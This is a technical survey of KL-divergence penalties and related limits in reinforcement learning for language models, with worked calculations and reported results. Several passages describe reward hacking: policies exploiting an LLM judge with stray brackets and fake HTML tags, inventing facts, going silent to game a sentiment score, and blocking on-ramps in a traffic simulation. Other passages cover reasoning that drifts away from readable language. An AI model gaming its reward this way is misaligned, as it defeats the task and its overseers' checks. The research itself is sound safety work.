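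True reward is hard to measure. If human raters compare each saved policy with the base, estimating the win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons per policy. A larger reward model, or a second one fitted to held-out comparisons, is cheaper but may make the same mistakes as the proxy. Disagreement between the two is a useful warning, but they can also agree when both are wrong.

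An average can also hide opposite problems. Bai and colleagues found that an early chatbot was over-optimised for harmlessness but could still have become more helpful. It recommended therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, policies trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent things, such as studies, laws or towns, in at least 97% of test questions, while average gold reward stayed level. Designers therefore need a separate curve for each kind of prompt and failure they care about.

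The resulting budget applies only to the proxy, prompts and training method that produced the curve. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true reward began to fall. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 held-out questions while its logged divergence rose from 0.001 to 0.007. Those values are probably averages per token, but even then 0.007 adds up to only about 2 nats over a 300-token answer. True reward could also fall suddenly at divergences beyond the measured range, particularly if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the case that *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyses.

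## 2024–2026: what a small divergence still permits

Measured reward curves help designers choose a KL budget for a policy's average answer. That budget gives much less control over rare behaviour, because the KL divergence is an average and rises only with the logarithm of how much more common a behaviour becomes. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers worked out what a policy can do within a small budget and tested stricter penalties.

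### How common a rare behaviour can become

Suppose a behaviour has probability p under the base and q under the policy. The divergence between them is at least

q log (q/p) + (1 − q) log [(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

and it equals this amount if the policy changes only how often the behaviour occurs. If p is one in a million and the budget is 5 nats, the largest q that fits is 0.41. The policy can therefore show a one-in-a-million behaviour in 41% of its answers and stay within budget.

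| Budget (nats) | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

Making the behaviour rarer in the base distribution helps little. If its base probability is one in a billion, a KL budget of 5 nats still allows it up to 27% of the time. The budget rules it out completely only if its base probability is exactly zero.

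A policy approaches these upper limits only if the behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives, but the difference can be small when β is low. At a β of about 0.074, one extra point of reward raises the behaviour's probability from one in a million to about 41%.

### Capping the probability ratio

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent told only to make money on the stock market, which would have no reason to avoid causing a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the base distribution's actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to their base probabilities.

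No action can then become more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base. With f = 0.67%, this factor is 148 and the divergence is log 148, or 5 nats. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the base can reach at most 0.015%, compared with as much as 41% under a KL budget of the same size. The expected amount of any harm also grows by at most this factor, even if nobody has defined the harm. A comment in *explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, summarises Taylor's main theorem: if all we know about the true cost is that its expected value under the base is within some bound, we can't do better than a quantilizer.

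Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, because it never makes a behaviour more than n times as likely. Building the cap into a trained network is harder. A commenter on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, calls training quantilizers an open problem.

The cap must also apply to the whole sequence of actions, because a cap of 148 on each of ten steps allows a factor of 148¹⁰ overall. A quantilizer's safety depends on how safe its base is. If the base causes a serious accident once in a thousand actions, a factor of 148 allows about one in seven.

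### When the proxy's errors have a heavy tail

The worst case for a KL budget is a rare answer with an enormous proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues prove that proxy reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

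Take a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 2, for which the probability of an error above x is 1/x² when x is at least 1. The mean error is 2. Errors above t = 1,000,000 have a probability of 10⁻¹². Suppose the policy raises this probability to 1/(log t)², or 0.0052, and changes nothing else about how it ranks answers. Each of these answers adds more than a million points, so mean proxy reward rises by more than 5,000. The divergence is at most

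0.0052 × log 10¹² = 2/log t = 0.145 nats

With t = 10¹², the limit falls to 0.072 nats and the gain exceeds a billion. If the proxy reward were Gaussian, a divergence of 0.145 nats could raise its mean by at most 0.54 standard deviations.

A stronger penalty doesn't help, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so no optimal tilt exists. The policy in the example leaves more than 99% of its answers essentially unchanged, so true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if true reward has a light tail, it approaches its level under the base policy as the divergence approaches zero.

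Adjusting β to hold the divergence at a target probably doesn't help either. The informal argument is that a policy can increase proxy reward by exploiting the proxy more often, exploiting it more extremely, or giving better answers the rest of the time. Once extreme exploits are available, making them more extreme raises proxy reward the most for a given divergence, and better answers use up part of the divergence budget. Selecting answers above a proxy threshold, as a quantilizer does, has a related weakness. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the average true reward of the selected answers falls back to the base's level as the threshold rises, although a quantilizer would still limit the harm.

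Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of true reward. The factor exp((true reward + error)/β) then splits into one factor for true reward and one for error, and the tilt changes true reward exactly as it would if the proxy had no errors. Lowering β keeps raising true reward, without limit if true reward has no upper bound.

It is a strong assumption that the proxy's errors are independent of true reward. Suppose true reward follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the proxy makes errors with a variance of 4 on answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1 but is exact on all others. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all the answers with extremely high proxy scores come from the middle group, so selecting more strongly for proxy score can't raise true reward above 1. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains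 why earlier experiments found over-optimisation even though reward models appear to have light tails.

They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot with the larger one. The scores looked roughly Gaussian, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chatbot, but the chatbot's log-probability for it was −1,340. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

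These results are reassuring about the two models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Other rewards may have heavier tails. Financial returns do, for example, and a stock-trading agent might receive its profit as reward. Clipping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it would also remove the agent's reason to avoid enormous losses.

### A base that is itself an imitation

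A pretrained language model imitates the people who wrote its training text. Designers may trust those people, but the KL penalty measures divergence from the pretrained model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy and the people can both be close to the pretrained model in KL divergence while the policy is infinitely far from the people.

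For example, suppose that people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule the action out from its data. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because they never take the action. Reinforcement learning can make the action more common with only a modest increase in the policy's divergence from the imitator.

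Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might describe how people act, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights using Bayes' rule. For each program that describes ordinary human behaviour, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward, so data from before the event cannot change their relative weight.

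If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the second program's weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. A policy that follows the second program therefore uses at most Δ log 2, or 0.69Δ nats, of the KL budget. For 20 extra bits, that is at most 14 nats. The switch probably needs many more bits, since its code must describe the reward, the event and a search for good actions. But the bound doesn't grow with how long the policy goes on to act. More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

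Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B. In a written conversation, a policy played a teacher and the base model played the student. The teacher's reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies were. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because either it stopped restraining the policy once the policy found a good strategy, or the policy never found one. The researchers therefore built a network that takes a KL budget as an input and can't exceed it.

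With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The policy used much of its budget to establish the silence, after which the base model also predicted silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it chose the base model's over the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat policy's 89%.

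A policy that always did something people do once in 22,000 conversations would diverge from them by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt, though they didn't measure it, that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the 10-nat policy was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch an imitator to a simple behaviour with a small divergence, but it doesn't test the claim about unprecedented events.

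A learned base can also fail because its variance is too small. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) held the average actions of a learned base constant and reduced the variance around them. The KL term and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable. If two Gaussian policies differ by 0.1 in their means, the divergence is 0.005 nats when both have a standard deviation of 1, but 50 nats when both have a standard deviation of 0.01.

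Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability any model assigns. Suppose one model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy within k nats of the imitator is then also within k nats of the people.

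Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model, so the proposal hasn't been tested experimentally. In theory, requests for help become rare over time, but someone still has to be available to answer them.

### Chi-squared penalties

Between a KL budget and a strict cap on the probability ratio lies the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

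χ² = E[π(a)/π₀(a)] − 1

with actions drawn from π. (Some papers halve it.) For the quantilizer above, the ratio is always 148, so χ² is 147 and KL is 5 nats. Using each of the three measures as a limit gives very different protection:

| Limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|
| KL of 5 nats | 41% |
| χ² of 147 | 1.2% |
| Ratio of 148 | 0.015% |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² is the right measure when a reward model has learned only from the base's answers. If the model's root-mean-square error on those answers is ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average absolute error on the policy's answers to

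ε √(1 + χ²)

A χ² budget limits the policy's average reward error in terms of ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base distribution, but a KL budget does not. Suppose the reward model is exact except for an error of 1,000 on one in a million of the base distribution's answers, so that ε = 1. The policy's average error is then at most about 12 if χ² = 147, but it can be 411 with a KL budget of 5 nats.

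χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. The logarithm keeps a KL term in the penalty, which is needed because a χ² penalty alone can reduce probabilities to exactly zero, and that breaks DPO's derivation. When rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, while a KL penalty allows a factor of up to exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, these factors are about 21 and 485 million.

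Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO perform about equally at DPO's usual setting, shown in the first row. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a badly chosen β. Some of that advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO stayed closer to the base in KL at the same β.

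The best β for χPO still depends on quantities that designers don't know. A χ² budget is also hard to use for long texts, because their probability ratios can be so large that a few dominate any estimate of χ².

### Penalties on the states a policy visits

For an agent that acts many times, small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for a simulated diabetic patient. Its proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly smaller doses. Its choices stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

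They propose measuring the divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit. Their theory assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ under the base. Measuring each gain over the base in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)] / ρ

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 4, true reward rises by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 25, the lower bound is −1.25, so the policy may be worse than the base. Designers can use this bound as a check, although they have to estimate ρ without full access to the true reward.

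The researchers compared penalties in five settings, where higher scores are better. Each score is the median true reward of five runs at the best coefficient:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
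| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Replacing KL with χ² made little difference when the penalty applied only to actions. In glucose control, most of the improvement came from penalising changes in the states visited, while the gridworld needed both χ² and the state penalty. The chatbot has no separate scores for the state penalty because it gives a single answer, which makes penalising states equivalent to penalising actions.

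How often a policy visits each state is harder to calculate than its action probabilities, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's states from the base's, and retrain it as the policy changes. This adds computation and another source of error. The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best coefficient, which designers without that reward couldn't do.

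### Loss of diversity

A KL penalty may also preserve less variety in a policy's answers than designers expect. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the base solves a problem by a common method 20% of the time, by a rare method 0.2% of the time, and otherwise fails. If both solutions earn the same reward and β is low, the policy uses the common method about 99% of the time and the rare one about 1%.

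GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this concentration comes from the objective, so a better training algorithm won't remove it. When the penalty is weak and correct answers get equal rewards, the optimal policy tends to put most of its probability on a single kind of good answer, whichever direction of KL is used.

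*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the same optimum more favourably. It proves that every action possible under the base keeps a positive probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. In the example, eight answers have an 8% chance of including the rare method.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that the optimum covers all the high-reward regions. In the example, adding β log 100 to the reward for the rare method would make the two methods equally likely. They report that their version improved both diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules.

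*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL term counteracts but does not remove. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If the update treats this scaled reward as a constant, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to reward, which are 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for A, B and C. A KL penalty then only pulls the policy from these probabilities towards the base.

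*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also trains a policy to match a distribution instead of maximising reward. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model produced more varied solutions. However, the target includes the base's probabilities, so two answers of equal length and reward keep the same relative odds as under the base. Since the target doesn't treat all good answers equally, the better results must come from how the method trains the policy or how strongly it weights reward.

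### Limiting damage without repairing the reward

The best argument for the KL penalty is how badly policies can do without it. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a policy trained without a penalty raised the average speed by blocking on-ramps, which kept the highway clear while other cars waited indefinitely. Its true reward was 25 times worse than the base policy's. With the ordinary KL penalty on actions, the learned policy did better than the base policy in this simulation, and either better or only slightly worse in the other four settings.

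KL is also safer than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues consider a limit on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A 1% limit would let a policy do something 1% of the time even if the base never does it, whereas any finite KL budget would forbid it. They also prove that, under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward.

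Still, limiting drift does not correct the reward model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues, in their work on robust regret, accept that such limits can be useful but object that they also suppress real improvements. Their method instead assumes that the reward model may be wrong by a total of δ on each prompt. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in expected reward between that policy and the best one under the corrected rewards.

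In the three-action example with δ = 2, always picking C has a worst-case regret of 1, because the true reward for B might be 3. Picking C 75% of the time and B 25% lowers the worst-case regret to 0.75. This calculation doesn't use the base. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the method's peak gold reward was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. A more familiar robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79 because it was too cautious. Wang and colleagues add no KL penalty to the objective, but they measure the divergence during training and use it to set δ.

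## 2025–2026: training reasoning models and agents without the penalty

Developers use a KL penalty mainly because they don't fully trust the reward. In 2025 and 2026, many trained models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Over-optimisation is less of a danger on these tasks, and several leading training recipes dropped the penalty.

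### Checkable rewards

Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and returned a score from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

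| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the reward came from the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. When it came from the judge, models trained without the penalty learned to exploit it with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model ended up far worse than it started. The penalty was therefore worth using only when the reward was easy to exploit.

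Many developers who kept a penalty made it so small that it hardly affected the theoretical optimum. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate that with β = 0.001 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with three combinations of reward scale and β. Accuracy levelled off earliest when the penalty was weakest relative to the reward, but the strongest penalty gave the lowest final accuracy. They favour dropping the fixed base because it permanently ties the policy to an old distribution.

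Even a tiny KL coefficient β preserves the base model's relative odds between equally correct answers. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same reward, however strange its wording.

DeepSeek kept GRPO's penalty when it trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. Two open recipes from March 2025, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, left it out. DAPO's developers argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were also trained without the penalty, while a 2025 report from the Kimi team at Moonshot AI describes keeping it for stability. By 2026 Kimi had dropped the penalty too. Lambert reports that the recipe for Kimi K3 has no KL penalty or reference policy, and that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement".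 Removing it also saves the memory and computation needed to run a frozen copy of the base.

A reward that a program can check may still be wrong. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 14,601 tasks for agents that type commands into a terminal. Another language model, used to inspect the tests, flagged 76.4% of them as too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% of tasks as giving the answer away. Training on the repaired tasks raised the agent's score on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark to 65.6%, compared with 59.8% for training on the originals.

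### A terminal agent trained at β = 0

Ivison and colleagues trained their main agent from Qwen 3.5 9B with no KL penalty (β = 0). Each attempt could use up to 64 commands and 65,536 tokens. The agent's score on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. Its score on competition mathematics, with the same tools, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, so the gains from training without a penalty extended beyond terminal tasks.

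Lambert, a co-author of the paper, says in his lecture that the team also tried a small KL penalty. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. He gives no figures for either effect.

Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues attribute the improvement in stability to calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampling more attempts at each task, and making the simulated computers more reliable. Better infrastructure alone could allow a run to train smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300. Lambert adds that instability grew when the agent took more than 10 turns and was absent when it took fewer than 5.

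These remedies suggest that the cause is a mismatch in probabilities rather than distance from the base. The training text often comes from an older version of the policy, or from software that computes slightly different probabilities, and the errors multiply over a long text. If every token's probability is off by 0.1% in the same direction, the probability of a 10,000-token text is off by a factor of about 22,000. Pulling the policy towards its original base doesn't correct this mismatch.

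### Trust regions around the sampling policy

Recipes without a KL penalty usually still limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the samples. PPO and GRPO do so by clipping large relative changes in the probability of each sampled token. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that relative change is the wrong measure for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely.

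If clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability to 20%, it blocks an update that raises the probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, a 100-fold increase that moves less than a thousandth of the total probability. But it allows a drop from 0.99 to 0.80, because that is a 19% change, even though it moves almost a fifth of the total.

Their method, DPPO, measures the amount of probability moved. The total variation between the sampling policy μ and the current policy π is

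TV = ½ E[|π(a)/μ(a) − 1|]

with tokens drawn from μ. PPO in effect judges this average from a single sample. Calculating it exactly requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, so the simplest version of DPPO treats the choice as the sampled token against everything else. The total variation is then |π(a) − μ(a)|. If it exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further, DPPO ignores that token. With the threshold of 0.1 that Ivison and colleagues used, the rare token in the example may change and the common one may not.

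Qi and colleagues prove that the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus

2T(T − 1) D² R

where T is the maximum length in tokens, D the largest total variation at any position, and R the largest absolute reward. For 1,000 tokens and D = 0.1, this term is about 20,000 times the largest reward, so the guarantee is empty at practical settings. The experiments are better evidence. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a 30-billion-parameter model trained more stably with DPPO than with GRPO and reached higher scores. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use similar rules that discard a token's update when the two policies disagree too much.

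Like other trust regions, these rules don't limit total drift, because μ moves with the policy. A token with a probability of 0.01 under the base can gain 0.1 in each of nine rounds and reach 0.91 without crossing the threshold. The divergence from the base at that position is then at least 3.9 nats. DPPO also doesn't pull the token back toward the base, since it only discards updates.

Drift can level off even without a penalty. Lambert shows a training run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with β = 0 in which the reward kept rising over about a million attempts, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

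### RL's Razor

One explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

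Both methods could learn the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting of old skills at the same level of performance on the new ones. Forgetting increased with divergence from the original model, as Lambert reports. The R² was 0.71 for the language models. The 0.96 he quotes comes from a toy problem in which a small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and was tested on pictures of clothing.

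These results use KL(π₀‖π), whereas the usual penalty is KL(π‖π₀). In the toy problem, KL(π‖π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Changes in the network's weights were much poorer predictors, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58.

The best evidence that the divergence matters more than the algorithm comes from changing the training examples. In the toy problem, many ways of labelling the digits earn full marks. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the labelling closest to the base, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Whether or not they also penalised wrong answers, the two methods that learned from the model's own answers stayed closer to the base than the two that learned from answers written elsewhere.

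The reason is easiest to see with rewards of 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the base succeeds. Sampling from the base and keeping only the successes gives the policy

π(a) = π₀(a) / p for correct answers, and 0 for the rest

Among all policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL(π‖π₀), which is log(1/p). If B and C are both correct in the three-action example, then p = 0.3, and the closest perfect policy picks B two thirds of the time and C one third, with a KL of 1.20 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all show C would bring the KL to 2.30 nats. For any given success rate, keeping the correct answers in their original proportions minimises the divergence in both directions.

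Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the perfect policy closest to the base, even without a penalty, if the set of possible policies is convex and some technical conditions hold. Neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, so the theorem supports a tendency but doesn't guarantee it. Designers also can't use this tendency to control how far the policy drifts. It limits drift least when the task demands something new, because even the closest perfect policy is then far from the base. If the base succeeds half the time, a policy that always succeeds must have a KL divergence from it of at least 0.69 nats. If the base succeeds once in a million attempts, the minimum is 13.8 nats.

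The link between divergence and forgetting may also be looser than these experiments suggest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that models forgot less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. But across its models, methods and data sets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less than models with a smaller one.

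### Weighting tokens and resetting the base

Developers can also keep a penalty but loosen it where it does the most harm. The standard penalty gives every token the same weight, although a few tokens determine how a solution will go. Jia and colleagues describe earlier research in which the reasoning branched at the tokens where the policy was most uncertain. In that research, updating the policy on these tokens alone worked at least as well as updating it on every token.

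This suggests a smaller penalty at the forks. Suppose the base chooses a certain method 5% of the time and the policy raises this to 80%. The divergence at that token is 1.9 nats. A tenth of the normal weight reduces the penalty there from 1.9β to 0.19β, while the words that carry out the method stay as closely tied to the base as before. However, limiting the weighted total constrains the policy much less. A budget of 5 would allow 50 nats of divergence if all the changes were at forks, and the reduced weight also applies when the policy chooses a harmful method.

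Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two methods that Jia and colleagues discuss, take nearly the opposite approach. They restrain only the tokens whose updates reduce entropy most, in order to keep the policy's choices varied. Decisive tokens need less restraint if the greater danger is failing to find a new method, and more if it is settling on one too early.

Another compromise is to reset the base to the current policy from time to time, as Ackermann and colleagues did. The equivalence between several such rounds and one run with a weaker penalty follows from the exponential tilt. If each round reaches its optimum, the first gives

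π₁(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

The second round tilts π₁ in the same way:

π₂(a) ∝ π₁(a) exp(r(a)/β) ∝ π₀(a) exp(2r(a)/β)

Each further round multiplies by exp(r(a)/β) again, so after k rounds

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(k r(a)/β)

This is the original base tilted at β/k. In the three-action example, two rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5.

The advantage Ackermann and colleagues found for resets must therefore come from the training process. It did not appear in every setting. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

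| Task | Model | Fixed base | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen, 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% |

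Resets helped greatly in three of the four summarisation settings but not on general instructions. The derivation compares exact optima, but real training stops before reaching them, so the path it takes can affect the result. Ackermann and colleagues tracked the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the expected reward responds to small changes in the network. The norm jumped after each reset, while the reward rose quickly, and fell only after the reward had stopped improving. As it fell, the reward model also became more accurate on the policy's answers. They therefore continued each round well past the point where the reward levelled off, so that the next round could start from a policy whose answers the reward model scored more accurately.

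They tested this explanation by penalising the gradient norm directly, with no KL penalty. On general instructions, this beat both the fixed base and the resets at all three model sizes, with 59.2% for the largest. In the mathematics experiment with the judge, it raised the larger model's accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the KL penalty. A flawed reward therefore calls for some restraint, but not necessarily a limit on distance from the base. The method offers no protection if the reward model is wrong across a broad region where small changes don't alter the reward.

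### Language drift

A checkable reward usually depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't constrain the reasoning written before it. Developers and safety researchers read this reasoning to see what a model is trying to do. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how it departs from ordinary language. In one of their examples, a model working out the price of grooming a dog confuses it with the price of the dog. They focus on language that is unusual but still useful to the model, and exclude the gibberish that comes from fooling a reward model.

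They define language drift as

LD(π) = E[KL(human‖π)]

where "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and the average is over prompts. Nobody can calculate this distribution, so it serves only for the proofs. The theorems also assume that both people and models give every possible text some probability, that texts have a maximum length, and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

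The first theorem is that training on reward alone can raise the reward at every step while the policy moves arbitrarily far from human language. The second theorem is that this drift has a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning, provided that each step fits the example distribution at least as well as the one before. The loss averages −log π(text) over the examples, so it would exceed its starting value if the policy made any possible example too unlikely.

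Both results are weaker than they sound. The limit for supervised fine-tuning depends on the least likely text in the example distribution and can be extremely large. Drift can also grow without limit while the policy's language stays normal. Suppose people use two phrasings equally often, and a policy almost always uses the first, giving the second a probability of exp(−200). Its drift is about 99 nats, even though everything it writes is normal. An ordinary KL budget doesn't prevent this, because it limits the divergence in the other direction.

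The third theorem is the claimed trade-off, that a higher limit on drift always allows a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable at the frontier without giving up performance.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The best policy gives the most likely correct answer every time, while people sometimes give other answers, so the drift grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty. If people solve a problem 90% of the time, a policy that solves it 99.9% of the time needs only 0.37 nats of drift, and one that solves it 99.9999% of the time needs 1.06. Either policy's correct solutions can read exactly like people's.

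Sullivan and Koller accept that all the drift can come from the answers, but reply that correct answers after human-like wrong reasoning would mean the words had changed meaning. This matters most for problems people usually get wrong. But the policy could also learn to write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce. If people succeed 1% of the time and the policy 99%, the drift is at least 4.5 nats, even though every word can still be clear. The definition counts getting better at a problem as drift, so it can't distinguish improved skill from unreadable reasoning.

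Their experiments measure readability more directly. They trained three small base models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics problems, with five runs of reinforcement learning using DAPO and five of supervised fine-tuning on written solutions for each model. Three other small models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed what answer it would reach. A solution counted as more readable the more often they guessed correctly.

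| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in readability | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |

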